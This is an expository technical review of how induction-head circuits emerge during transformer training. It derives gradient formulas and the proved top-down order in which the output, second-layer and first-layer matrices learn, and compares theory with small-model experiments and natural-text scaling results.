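After its step, $W_K^2$ matches the trigger with the right tag, but the model still predicts close to chance. Every position from the first trigger onwards carries some of that tag, so the second layer attends slightly more to all of them and can't single out $t_o$ unless the first layer changes.

$W_K^1$ affects the loss through two softmaxes, one inside the other. Bietti and colleagues replace the outer one, in the second layer, with its linear approximation around zero:

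$$\bar\sigma(u)_t = \frac{1}{T}\,(1 + u_t - \bar u),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average score. They also let the first layer's scores depend on position vectors alone and its values on token embeddings alone. Let

$$m_s = x_T^\top W_K^2\, W_O^1 W_V^1\, x_s$$

measure how well the last token's query matches a tag made from the token at position $s$. Collecting the four terms of their Lemma 5 into one gives

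$$-\nabla_{W_K^1} L\,\Big|_{0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{1}\{y=k\} - \hat p(k|X)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T} (v_{k,t} - \bar v_k)\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s\le t} m_s\; p_t\,(p_s - \bar p_{1:t})^\top\Big],$$

where $\bar p_{1:t}$ is the average of the first $t$ position vectors. The factor $v_{k,t} - \bar v_k$ contains $W_O^2$, and $m_s$ contains $W_K^2$. If either matrix is zero, the whole gradient is zero.

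Once both have learned, the two factors act as filters. The first is large only if position $t$ holds the answer. The second equals some constant $\alpha'$ if position $s$ holds the trigger, and is close to zero otherwise. The answer is at $t_o$ and the trigger at $t_o - 1$, so the gradient strengthens the association between $p_{t_o}$ and $p_{t_o-1}$. The first trigger appears at different positions in different sequences, so together the sequences build up the target memory $\sum_t p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top$. The head learns to attend one step back because answers come one step after triggers, not because the model favoured the previous position beforehand.

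With $t_q$ for the position of the first trigger, the result for $s \le t$ is approximately

$$p_t^\top W_K^1\, p_s \approx \frac{\eta\,\alpha\alpha'}{T\,t}\Big\{P(t_q = t-1)\Big(\mathbb{1}\{s = t-1\} - \frac{1}{t}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{1}{N}\Big)\Big\}.$$

### Why late positions learn slowly

Two factors in this formula depend on the position $t$. The $1/t$ outside the braces arises because the first layer attends evenly to $t$ positions, giving each a weight of $1/t$. A small change in one position's score therefore changes its weight by only about $1/t$ times as much. The other factor, $P(t_q = t-1)$, is the probability that the first trigger is just before $t$.

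In the theorem's data, the first trigger is equally likely to be at any position before $T$, so only the $1/t$ factor matters. This factor still has a large effect after the softmax. Suppose a step gives the previous position a score of 10 at $t = 64$. The head then gives that position 99.7% of its attention. At $t = 256$, the score is only 2.5 and there are 255 other positions, so the previous position gets under 5%.

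The full trigger-token task adds to the imbalance, because a trigger can occur many times and its first occurrence tends to be early. A token with frequency 1/65 appears by position 64 in about 63% of sequences, and by position 128 in about 86%. When Bietti and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens, $W_K^1$ stored the pairs for positions below 64 much faster than those for later positions, which were still weaker at the end of training. They suggest that the head only needs to work at the first appearance of each trigger, so most of the gradient goes to early positions.

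A recall probe that averages over all positions can therefore make $W_K^1$ look barely trained even though it already works at the positions that matter most.

### Relative positions remove the dependence

In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Shuo Wang and Issei Sato apply the same three steps to a model with relative positions. The key at position $s$, seen from position $t$, contains a vector $r_{s-t}$ for the distance between them, and the query contains only the token embedding. The target memory pairs each token $v$ with $r_{-1}$, and after one step from zero the strength of that pair is approximately

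$$w_E(v)^\top W_K^1\, r_{-1} \approx \frac{\eta\,\alpha\alpha'}{NT}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{P(t_q = t-1)}{t}.$$

The $1/t$ is still there, but inside a sum over all positions. A trigger anywhere in the sequence strengthens the same pair, and the head uses that pair at every position. The factor $1/N$ is there because each token is the answer in only one sequence out of $N$. The printed theorem omits this factor, although the sum it follows from includes it. For $N = 65$, $T = 256$ and a first trigger that is equally likely anywhere, the pair is about as strong as the one that absolute positions give at position 13. It is stronger than the pairs they give at later positions and weaker than those at the first dozen.

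Wang and Sato trained both kinds of model for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 256 tokens. With relative positions, $W_K^1$ stored over 90% of its target pairs. With absolute positions, it failed to store most of the pairs between positions 128 and 256, although those positions appeared throughout training.

They also trained on 128 tokens and tested on 256. The score for attention to the previous token fell from 0.55 to 0.20 with absolute positions, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 with relative ones. This is a weaker test of the $1/t$ effect, since a model with absolute positions gets no training on positions beyond 128. Even so, accuracy with absolute positions fell only from 83% to 79%. That fits the explanation by Bietti and colleagues, because in most sequences the trigger has already occurred at an early position where the head works.

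With relative positions, the head's attention to the previous token depends on what the current token is, so Wang and Sato expect the head to fail on tokens that never occurred in training. A head that pairs absolute positions doesn't depend on the current token and would still attend one step back.

### What the three-step theorem shows about order

The three steps make up Theorem 3 of Bietti and colleagues. They update one matrix at a time, each with its own step size, which can be as large as necessary. The theorem therefore shows that this schedule works, but it doesn't show that joint training would follow it.

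Even without the schedule, the formulas fix the order in which the three matrices first change, provided they all start at exactly zero in the simplified architecture and train together. The first step can change only $W_O^2$. $W_K^2$ first changes at the second step, and $W_K^1$ at the third. With random initial weights, this order is no longer fixed. After three small steps from zero, each matrix is still far from having learned its memory, and what happens next depends on how fast each one grows. Muşat and colleagues analyse this case, where all three parts of the circuit train together from zero.

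Han and Ghoshdastidar point out that earlier work of this kind did not address whether attention or output has to learn first. For their symbol-detection task, they proved that attention can't learn first, and that one output step, one attention step and then further training of the output layer reaches the solution. When they trained both layers jointly, the output weights singled out the target symbol before the attention weights did. This supports the view that $W_O^2$ learns before the attention matrices. However, their model has only one attention layer, so it can't show whether $W_K^2$ learns before $W_K^1$.

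### How good the approximations are

The derivation assumes that second-layer attention scores are small and that predictions stay near $1/N$. Both assumptions seem to conflict with the claim that $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ have already learned, but only mildly while the first layer is untrained.

In a finished circuit, $W_K^2$ must have a strength of about 10 to give one of 256 positions about 99% of the attention. But before the first layer has learned, the trigger's tag has a weight of at most $1/t_q$, so the scores are at most $10/t_q$. If the first trigger is at position 20 or later, the scores are at most 0.5 and the linear approximation is reasonable. The approximation is poor for earlier triggers, so the formula for $W_K^1$ is least reliable at the earliest positions, where it predicts the fastest learning.

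If $W_O^2$ also has strength 10, uniform attention gives a token that appears four times in 256 positions a logit of only 0.16. Most tokens appear two to six times, so their logits differ by less than 0.2 and their predicted probabilities also stay fairly close to $1/N$.

The error bound for $W_K^2$ looks like a more serious problem. Bietti and colleagues show that the useful term is of order $1/T$, and they bound the contribution of the remaining positions by a multiple of $T/N$. For the useful term to dominate, $N$ must be much larger than $T^2$. In their experiments $T^2$ is 65,536 and $N$ is 65, so $N$ would have to be about 1,000 times larger just to equal $T^2$. They call the bound crude and note that a much finer one is possible. They get $T/N$ by adding the sizes of two averages that in fact almost cancel.

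In the simplified model, every wrong tag must have the same coefficient by symmetry, because all tokens are equally common and swapping the names of two tokens other than the trigger changes nothing on average. The tag weights at each position add up to one, so their differences from the average add up to zero, as in the table above. If the trigger's own tag has coefficient $c$, each wrong tag therefore has $-c/(N-1)$.

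The right pair then wins as long as $c$ is positive. Chance copies of the answer elsewhere in the sequence reduce $c$ slightly, from about $4.1/T$ to $4.0/T$ for $N = 65$ and $T = 256$. So the one-step result holds at the sizes used in the experiments, and $N$ does not have to exceed $T^2$. The argument leaves out the rare sequences in which the answer is the trigger, and it still assumes infinite data and orthogonal embeddings.

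The $O(1/N)$ error in the formula for $W_K^1$ shrinks in the same way. A position that doesn't follow the trigger holds the answer with probability of about $1/N$, and $\bar v_k$ subtracts the answer's share of the whole sequence, which is about $1/N + 1/T$. The $1/N$ terms cancel, leaving each wrong pair with about $-1/T^2$ inside the braces, compared with $1/T$ for the right one. Without this cancellation, the error would be a problem here too, since $1/65$ is about four times $P(t_q = t-1) = 1/255$.

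### What the simplified inputs leave out

The choice of inputs to each matrix is harder to justify. In a real transformer, queries, keys and values are all computed from the same residual stream. The simplified model computes each from only the part the circuit needs, which excludes other information that the same gradient steps would store in the matrices.

In a sequence of 256, the answer fills about five positions, none of which holds the trigger, and the trigger fills two positions overall. If the keys of the second layer also contained the raw token embeddings, the step on $W_K^2$ would therefore pair the trigger with its own embedding at about $-10/T$, compared with $4/T$ for the target pair. The head would first learn not to attend to copies of the trigger, and would learn more slowly to attend to the trigger's tag. Learning to ignore the copies would not harm the circuit, but it is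 not part of the target memory.

$W_K^1$ would also get a gradient earlier if the second layer's values included the first layer's output. It could then affect the prediction through those values as soon as $W_O^2$ had learned, even with $W_K^2$ at zero. This gradient would increase first-layer attention to positions that hold the answer, wherever they are, and not to the previous position in particular. So $W_K^1$ could start changing early without getting closer to its target.

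Position vectors can do more damage. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, kept them in both the queries and the keys. Their model has one attention layer, and each position's embedding includes the previous token, so there is no $W_K^1$ to learn. They take one step on the value matrix, which corresponds to $W_O^2$, and one on the key-query matrix. Each training sequence has $\ell$ filler tokens, the trigger, the answer, another $\ell$ filler tokens and the trigger again, so the answer is always exactly in the middle.

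When $\ell$ has a single value, the key-query step stores two solutions. One is the induction head, which pairs the trigger with positions whose previous token was the trigger. The other is a positional shortcut, which pairs the last position with the middle of the sequence and the position after it. Both predict the training data, but the shortcut fails when the two stretches of filler differ in length.

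Which one wins depends on how varied the lengths are. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of length $\ell$, the relevant measure is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

A single length gives $R = 1$. Lengths spread evenly from 10 to 19 give 0.14, and those from 10 to 109 give 0.04. Kawata and colleagues proved that the trained model works on sequences with unequal gaps if $R$ is below one threshold, and fails on some if $R$ is above another. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers. More triggers favour the shortcut because every sequence of a given length strengthens the same positional pair, while only sequences that contain a trigger strengthen that trigger's own pair.

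Kawata and colleagues also proved a version for finite data, which Bietti and colleagues' theorem lacks. The number of sequences it requires for the value step grows as $N^5$, which is over a billion for 65 tokens. Like the $T/N$ bound, this condition is sufficient but probably far from necessary, since tens of thousands of tokens were enough in the recall experiment on $W_O^2$.

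## Training all three matrices at once: a proved order and its timing

Muşat and colleagues let all three matrices train together from zero, whereas in the three-step theorem they are updated one at a time. They simplified the task and the model until each matrix was reduced to a single number, then proved the order in which the matrices emerge and how the waiting times grow with context length.

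### The item-label task

Each sequence contains $N$ pairs of an item and a label, followed by a query that repeats one of the items. The model must output that item's label. With three pairs, the sequence might be $a_1\,b_1\,a_2\,b_2\,a_3\,b_3\,a_2$, and the answer is $b_2$. From here on, $N$ is the number of pairs and no longer the vocabulary size.

The task has no fixed vocabulary. Items and labels are random vectors of $D$ numbers, drawn afresh for every sequence, so the model gains nothing by memorising them. The position vectors are random too. In pair $i$, the item carries a vector $p_i$ and the label carries $Mp_i$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix that swaps the two halves of a vector. The query carries no position vector. A head can't learn to attend to position 7, for example, because that position's vector changes with each sequence, but it can learn that a label's position vector is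 always $M$ times its item's. One number can therefore describe the whole previous-token head, much as a single stored pair can serve every position when positions are relative.

The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. It has merged key-query matrices, no value matrices and no feed-forward layers. It appends each head's output to the residual stream, whereas an ordinary transformer adds it. The stream at each position starts with $2D$ numbers, half for the token and half for the position, and grows to $4D$ after the first layer and $8D$ after the second. Copied items therefore occupy their own slots, so the second layer can distinguish them from the original items without a random matrix to transform the copies.

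The design goes back to *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023). *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that a transformer that appends can compute the same functions as an ordinary one with the same depth and number of heads. This result concerns only what the two kinds of model can represent, so gradient descent may still take them through different stages.

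### Why training stays in 19 dimensions

The three weight matrices together have $28D^2$ entries, or 28,672 for $D = 32$. If they start at zero and are trained on the population loss, only 19 independent numbers change.

The proof uses symmetry. Suppose we rotate every item and label in the data by the same orthogonal matrix $E$. This turns a block $G$ of the average gradient that connects tokens with tokens into $E^\top G E$. But the rotated data are exactly as likely as the original data, so the average gradient must stay the same. The block therefore satisfies $G = E^\top G E$ for every rotation $E$, which is possible only if $G$ is a multiple of the identity. A single number then determines all $D^2$ entries of the block.

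Blocks that connect tokens with positions are zero, because flipping the sign of all position vectors doesn't change the data's distribution but negates these blocks. Blocks that connect positions with positions have two free parameters, the coefficients of the identity and of $M$, because the allowed rotations must preserve the relation between an item's position and its label's position.

The first layer's key-query matrix has one token block and one position block, which together have three numbers. The second layer reads both the original and copied versions of the tokens and positions, so it has four blocks of each kind and 12 numbers. The output layer can build its prediction from four token slots, which adds four numbers and brings the total to 19. The weights start at zero, which already has this structure, and every gradient step preserves it, so training stays within these 19 dimensions.

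### The three numbers that form the circuit

In simulations of the full model, three of the 19 numbers ended up much larger than the rest, and together they make up an induction circuit:

- $\gamma$ multiplies the block of the output layer that outputs whatever token the second head retrieved. It corresponds to $W_O^2$.
- $\beta$ multiplies the block that matches the query with items the first head has copied. It corresponds to $W_K^2$.
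- $\alpha$ multiplies the block that makes each label attend to the item before it. It corresponds to $W_K^1$.

The loss dropped when these three numbers rose. Muşat and colleagues then trained the model again with the other 16 held at zero. The three remaining curves looked almost the same as before but rose slightly earlier, so the circuit can form without the other numbers. These runs used stochastic gradient descent on Gaussian inputs, with 16 pairs, $D = 32$ and 256 sequences per step.

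The ablation addresses the concern, left open by the three-step derivation, that $W_K^1$ might receive a gradient through another route before $W_K^2$ has learned. The full model contains such a route, because one of the four output numbers acts on items and labels that both heads have passed along. The gradient through this route initially moves $\alpha$ away from the circuit, because a label that attends to its own item attends less to earlier labels, and only labels can be answers. Judging by the similar curves, the effect is small.

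They also trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer on eight pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 32. They started from random weights and used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. After 300 steps, the transformer's weight products showed the same three patterns, plus some noise. This supports the choice of the three numbers, but the final weights can't show which pattern came first.

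*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) had already modelled an induction head with three corresponding parameters, which set the attention scores directly. Muşat and colleagues derive their parameters from a transformer's weights.

### The loss and its three gradients

For the timing, Muşat and colleagues train only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, assume that all input vectors have length 1 and are exactly at right angles, and always query the last pair. They also stop positions from attending to themselves. Two attention weights then describe everything the model does:

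$$a = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2}, \qquad p = \frac{s}{s + 2N - 1} \quad\text{with}\quad s = e^{\beta a}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of attention that the last label gives to its own item in the first layer, and $p$ is the share that the query gives to the right label in the second. With all parameters at zero, these are $1/(2N-1)$ and $1/(2N)$. The loss is the squared distance between the model's output and the right label, which works out as

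$$L = (1 - \gamma p)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2 (1-p)^2}{2N-1}.$$

The first term is the part of the correct label missing from the output. The second comes from the other $2N-1$ items and labels that the head mixes in.

Under gradient flow, each parameter moves at a speed equal to minus the derivative of the loss. Writing a dot for the rate of change over time, the three equations are

$$\dot\gamma = 2p - 2\gamma\Big(p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2N-1}\Big),$$

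$$\dot\beta = 2\,a\,\gamma\,p\,(1-p)\Big[1 - \gamma\Big(p - \frac{1-p}{2N-1}\Big)\Big],$$

$$\dot\alpha = \beta\,(1-a)\,\dot\beta .$$

The dependence found earlier for whole matrices also holds for single factors. Here $\dot\beta$ is proportional to $\gamma$, and $\dot\alpha$ is proportional to both $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so only $\gamma$ can move when all three are zero.

Time in these equations is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Training the weights themselves makes each parameter move $D$ times more slowly, because its pattern is spread over $D$ entries of the matrix. All three slow by the same factor, so their order and the ratios between their gradients stay the same.

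### The theorem

Muşat and colleagues say that a parameter has emerged when it first passes 1/2. Their Theorem 2 states that, for large $N$, the three emergence times satisfy

$$T_\gamma < T_\beta < T_\alpha, \qquad T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \quad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \quad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2).$$

A time of $\Theta(N^2)$ lies between two fixed multiples of $N^2$ once $N$ is large. So $W_O^2$ emerges first, then $W_K^2$, then $W_K^1$, which matches the top-down prediction. A summary in the paper's appendix swaps the labels of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, but the detailed proof agrees with the theorem.

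The proof treats each stage in turn. While all three parameters are below 1/2, $\dot\gamma$ lies between about $1/(2N)$ and $1/N$, and $\dot\alpha$ and $\dot\beta$ are at most of order $1/N^2$. After $\gamma$ emerges, it stays between 1/2 and 3/2, and $\dot\beta$ is of order $1/N^2$. During this stage $\alpha$ stays behind $\beta$ because the factor $\beta(1-a)$ in the third equation is below 1. Once $\beta$ passes 1/2, $\dot\alpha$ is at least about $1/(8N^2)$, which bounds the remaining time until $\alpha$ emerges.

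The two factors of $1/N$ come from different heads. The second head spreads its attention evenly, so the right label gets only $1/(2N)$ of it, which slows both $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The first head leaves only a faint copy of the item at its label, which slows $\beta$ and $\alpha$ but not $\gamma$, because the output layer doesn't use the copy.

### How the three start

Near the start, attention is spread almost evenly, and the first equation simplifies to $\dot\gamma = (1-\gamma)/N$. Its solution is $\gamma = 1 - e^{-t/N}$, which is approximately $t/N$ for small $t$ and reaches 1/2 at $t = N\ln 2$.

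The second equation becomes $\dot\beta \approx \gamma/(2N^2)$. Inserting $\gamma \approx t/N$ and integrating gives a square. For $\alpha$, the third equation becomes $\dot\alpha \approx \beta\dot\beta$, whose integral is $\beta^2/2$, and that gives a fourth power:

$$\gamma \approx \frac{t}{N}, \qquad \beta \approx \frac{t^2}{4N^3}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{\beta^2}{2} \approx \frac{t^4}{32N^6}.$$

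These are the same three powers that Im and colleagues found, except that in their result both key-query matrices grow with the fourth power.

The powers of $t$ hold only while $\gamma$ is still well below 1. The link between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lasts much longer, because the third equation can be integrated exactly:

$$\alpha + \frac{e^{\alpha}-1}{2N-2} = \frac{\beta^2}{2}.$$

For large $N$, the fraction is negligible until $e^\alpha$ becomes comparable to $2N$, so $\alpha$ stays close to $\beta^2/2$ throughout the period the theorem covers. $\alpha$ therefore reaches 1/2 when $\beta$ reaches about 1.

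It also gives the constants that the theorem leaves open. Once $\gamma$ has settled near 1, $\dot\beta \approx e^{\beta^2/2}/(2N^2)$, and the time $\beta$ needs to reach a value $x$ is

$$t \approx N + 2N^2\int_0^x e^{-u^2/2}\,du .$$

The extra $N$ is the delay while $\gamma$ grows. Not counting this delay, $\beta$ emerges after about $0.96\,N^2$ and $\alpha$ after about $1.71\,N^2$. The integral stays finite even for infinite $x$, so $\beta$ diverges at about $2.51\,N^2$.

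### Fifty pairs, step by step

Take $N = 50$. $\gamma$ starts at a speed of $1/N = 0.02$ and passes 1/2 at $t \approx 35$. By then $\beta$ is about 0.002 and $\alpha$ about 0.000002. Over the next few hundred units of time $\gamma$ settles near 1, and $\beta$ moves at about $1/(2N^2) = 0.0002$, a hundred times more slowly than $\gamma$ did at first. Integrating the three equations numerically gives the following:

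| Time | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Attention to the right label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 1.00% | 0.993 |
| 2,440 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.01% | 0.990 |
| 4,310 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.02% | 0.990 |
| 6,150 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 14% | 0.50 |

The first three rows are the emergence times of $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$, which come in the proved order. Muşat and colleagues define in-context learning as having emerged once all three parameters exceed 1/2, which happens at $t \approx 4{,}310$, but the model is still poor at the task at that point. The query's attention to the right label is 1.02%, compared with 1% at the start, and the loss has barely changed since $\gamma$ settled.

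A score of 1/2 is too small to focus a softmax over 100 positions. The loss begins to fall noticeably only around $t = 6{,}100$, and then drops from 0.93 to 0.47 in about 11 units of time. The same smooth equations hold throughout, and the drop is sudden because each gain in $\alpha$ raises $a$, a larger $a$ speeds up $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ speeds up $\alpha$. The time of this runaway growth is also proportional to $N^2$, so the drop in the loss should follow the same law as the emergence times, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

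The order of $\beta$ and $\alpha$ also depends on the threshold. Because $\alpha$ follows $\beta^2/2$, it overtakes $\beta$ when both are near 2 (2.07 for $N = 50$). With a threshold of 1/2 or 1, $\beta$ comes first, but with a threshold of 3, $\alpha$ would come first. When the loss drops, $\alpha$ is the larger of the two. So "$W_K^2$ before $W_K^1$" correctly describes which matrix starts first, but it doesn't reliably show which is further along when the circuit begins to work.

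### The last matrix to start gets the larger gradient

The gradients reverse order in a similar way. By the third equation, the ratio of $\alpha$'s gradient to $\beta$'s is $\beta(1-a)$. While the first layer's attention is still nearly even, this ratio is almost exactly $\beta$, so $\alpha$'s gradient becomes the larger one once $\beta$ passes about 1.

For $N = 50$ the gradients of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cross at $\beta = 1.017$ and $t \approx 4{,}340$, just after $\alpha$ has emerged. The gradient of $\alpha$ is then larger, by a factor of up to 2.1. This factor shrinks once the first head's attention is nearly focused and $1-a$ becomes small, and $\beta$ has the larger gradient again when the loss falls to about 0.3.

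$\gamma$'s gradient is the largest at the start, then shrinks because $\gamma$ approaches the best value available under even attention. At $t \approx 230$ it falls below $\beta$'s gradient, which is then the largest until $t \approx 4{,}340$. After that, $\alpha$'s gradient is the largest through most of the drop in the loss.

On the long plateau, the largest gradient is a few ten-thousandths. While the loss is dropping, the gradients of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both around 0.3, close to a thousand times larger, and the gradient of $\gamma$ is about half that. A plot of the gradients on a linear scale would show a small bump for $\gamma$ at the start and then a single spike in which all three rise together, so the top-down order would be visible only on a logarithmic scale.

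### Simulated emergence times

Muşat and colleagues checked the theorem by training the three-parameter model for a range of values of $N$, with $D = 256$ and 64 sequences per step. The emergence times came in the predicted order, and the time in-context learning took to emerge approached a quadratic curve.

These runs use a threshold of 0.1 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, lowered from 1/2 to separate the two more clearly. When $N$ is large, $\alpha$ takes about 1.8 times as long as $\beta$ to reach 1/2, but about 4.3 times as long to reach 0.1. The ratio is larger at 0.1 because, by the relation between the parameters, $\beta$ is already at 0.45 when $\alpha$ reaches 0.1.

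These simulations share the theorem's assumptions, including orthonormal inputs, zero initialization and a query that always refers to the last pair. Under these assumptions, every sequence gives the same loss and the same gradient for the three parameters, so the runs had no sampling noise. They confirm the mathematics but don't test whether the assumptions fit a real transformer.

### Which assumptions carry the result

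The three numbers emerge in the same order if they start at small random values instead of zero. If $\alpha$ starts at $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$ at zero, then $\alpha - \alpha_0$ follows $\beta^2/2$, and $\alpha$ emerges first only if $\alpha_0$ is above about 0.375. If $\beta$ starts slightly below zero, $\alpha$ moves in the wrong direction for a while, but $\beta$ still grows and soon turns positive.

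Starting the whole matrices at random is a different case, because almost all of such a start lies outside the 19 dimensions. In their later paper, Musat and colleagues extend the symmetry argument to attention-only transformers with any number of layers and heads, separate query and key matrices and cross-entropy loss, on a broad class of tasks that includes this one. They prove that training which starts in a certain low-dimensional subspace stays there. They observe in experiments, but do not prove, that training which starts elsewhere moves towards the subspace.

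Always querying the last pair simplifies the second layer, because only one position, the last label, holds a copy of the queried item. It also makes that copy as weak as possible, since the last label spreads its attention over the most positions. With even attention in both layers, $\dot\beta$ equals $\gamma/N$ times the amount by which the copy at the right label exceeds the average over all positions. If the query refers to a random pair, the copy is often stronger, and for $N = 50$ the average excess is about 4.9 times larger. This factor grows roughly like $\ln N$, so as $N$ increases, at least the early growth of $\beta$ would slow down a little less than $N^2$ suggests. $\alpha$ would still start last, because $\dot\alpha$ is still zero when $\beta$ is zero.

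The squared error may matter more for the timing. It makes $\gamma$ stop near 1, because beyond that the error added by the wrong vectors outweighs the gain from the right one. Under cross-entropy with a large vocabulary, a larger $\gamma$ still helps even without focused attention, because it raises the probability of every token in the context relative to absent tokens. $\gamma$ would then keep growing, and so would $\beta$'s gradient. The initial order would stay the same, but there is no reason to expect a timing of exactly $N^2$.

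Orthonormal inputs require $D \ge 2N$. If the vectors overlap, the query also partly matches wrong items, and the loss no longer depends on $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $N$ alone. The ablation supports the restriction to three trainable numbers, but only in a few small settings.

### Does a longer context slow the circuit down?

A simpler model supports the claim that waiting times grow with the context. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a single attention layer that must pick out one relevant token among $T$ and apply a fixed linear map to it. Their gradient flow has two variables, one for the map and one for the attention. As in Muşat and colleagues' model, the attention gets no signal until the output weights have begun to learn.

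The initial plateau in that model lasts for a time proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,T$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the token dimension and $T$ is the sequence length. This time is linear rather than quadratic in $T$ because the model sets its attention scores directly. Its score for the relevant token doesn't depend on a faint copy left by an earlier layer, which caused the second factor of $N$. Repeating the relevant token $B$ times in the context shortens the plateau by a factor of $B$.

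The exponents vary with the training setup. When Zucchet and colleagues used the optimizer Adam to train a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer on a version of the task, the plateau lengthened as $T^{0.80}$. Training with plain stochastic gradient descent was much slower, and its speed depended more strongly on the task's difficulty. On associative recall, which requires an induction head, emergence again took longer when the context contained more pairs.

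On natural text, the number of training steps goes the other way. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on English web text with different batch sizes $B$ and context sizes $C$, and found that induction heads emerged after a number of updates proportional to

$$B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}.$$

Doubling the context length thus reduced the number of updates by about 35%, whereas Theorem 2 predicts the number would quadruple. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

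The two results come from different training setups. In the item-label task, each sequence has one scored prediction, and a longer context only adds wrong answers. In text, every token is a prediction, so a longer context gives more training signal per update. Aoyama and colleagues explain the earlier emergence this way. A longer context also contains more repeated pairs. Emergence did come later with longer contexts when measured in tokens instead of updates, but the number of tokens needed grew only as $C^{0.38}$.

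Scaling laws like these also do not determine how abrupt the change is. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, note that a true phase transition, in which the preferred solution jumps, and a smooth crossover can both have sharply defined timescales. They analysed the previous-token head alone, as a single layer trained to copy the preceding token. They varied the amount of training data, whereas Muşat and colleagues followed training time. With softmax attention, the best solution jumped from nearly even attention to the previous-token pattern at about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, attention was even with little data, and the previous-token pattern then sharpened gradually as the data increased.

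## What small trained transformers show

The proofs of the top-down order start from weights of exactly zero and average over unlimited data. Experiments on small transformers, trained from random weights on finite batches, still mostly confirm that the output matrix learns first, while attention is unfocused. The evidence that $W_K^2$ learns before $W_K^1$ is weaker, partly because attention patterns don't show this order well. None of these experiments recorded gradient norms.

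### Freezing matrices during training

Bietti and colleagues tested how the matrices depend on each other by keeping some of them at their random initial values until step 300 in each run. They trained their simplified two-layer model with $d = 128$ on the trigger-token task, with five random triggers per sequence and uniformly chosen output tokens. Each step used 512 fresh sequences of 256 characters. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each update. To study the circuit alone, they removed the feed-forward matrix $W_F$ and counted only the predictions after a trigger's second and later occurrences.

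The key-query matrices learned nothing while $W_O^2$ was frozen, as the gradient formula predicts for a random $W_O^2$. $W_O^2$ did store its pairs while both key-query matrices were frozen, but accuracy stayed poor.

The comparison between the two attention layers was less clear-cut. $W_K^2$ was easier to learn with $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ was with $W_K^2$ frozen. Judging by the formulas, this may be because $W_K^2$ can learn from the faint tags that an untrained first layer leaves, while a random $W_K^2$ is as likely to push $W_K^1$ away from its target as towards it. Training both layers together seemed to work better than freezing either one, and Bietti and colleagues suggest that each helps the other.

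These runs show which matrix needs which, but not when each one starts in a normal run.

### Training all the matrices together

When no matrix is frozen, the order of learning has to be inferred from when each matrix improves. Bietti and colleagues restored $W_F$, counted every prediction in the loss, and trained all four matrices on sequences with three random triggers. They tracked $W_O^2$ and the key-query matrices with recall probes. For $W_F$, they measured how far its predictions alone were from the true bigram probabilities.

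$W_F$ learned the bigrams first. The probe for $W_O^2$ also rose early, but predictions after triggers improved only a little. The complete circuit took longer to form, probably because the key-query matrices learned more slowly.

Later in training, $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ began to compete, and the scores of both got slightly worse. Once the induction head works, the input to $W_F$ also contains the token that the head retrieved. This can help $W_F$ select between the copied token and the usual bigram, a choice that is ambiguous when any character can be a trigger. The target memories then no longer exactly describe the best solution, so a falling probe score doesn't necessarily mean that a matrix has become less useful.

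A recall probe tests how well a single matrix works, rather than the whole circuit. It doesn't measure how strongly the matrix stores its pairs, how far the matrix has moved or how large its gradient is.

Musat and colleagues found a similar delay in a two-layer model where most tokens have a usual partner, which the model can memorise. It learned these fixed associations well before the circuit. They then proved how much this slows the circuit down. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries that use rare tokens with no memorised partner, and $f_v$ the share of the remaining queries whose partner differs from the usual one. Once the model has memorised the associations, the circuit's gradient shrinks by a factor of about

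$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v .$$

If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.19, so the circuit gets about a fifth of the gradient it would otherwise have. The same factor applies to all three parts of the circuit, so memorisation delays them without changing their order. Repetition instead increases the gradient, by a factor of about $b$ if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a long context.

### How the triggers affect each matrix

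The trigger-token task lets researchers vary how often each matrix receives a training signal. Bietti and colleagues found that the circuit formed more slowly when they used fewer triggers, used rarer fixed triggers, or chose triggers at random for each sequence. When they used a single fixed trigger, it was the most common character, and the rarer triggers were the sixth to tenth most common.

Based on its probes, the paper attributes the delays from fewer or rarer triggers to $W_O^2$, which learns only from output tokens. Both changes leave fewer of those tokens in the data. Random triggers mainly slow the key-query matrices, because $W_K^2$ must store a pair for every character that could be a trigger, instead of one to five pairs. Part of this difference comes from the measurement, because with fixed triggers the probe for $W_K^2$ tests only those triggers, which is easier than recalling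 all 65 characters.

The trained weights show a similar pattern. When output tokens were sampled uniformly, the pairs in $W_O^2$ were about equally strong. The pairs in $W_K^2$ were weaker for capital letters, which are rarer in the text and so were triggers less often.

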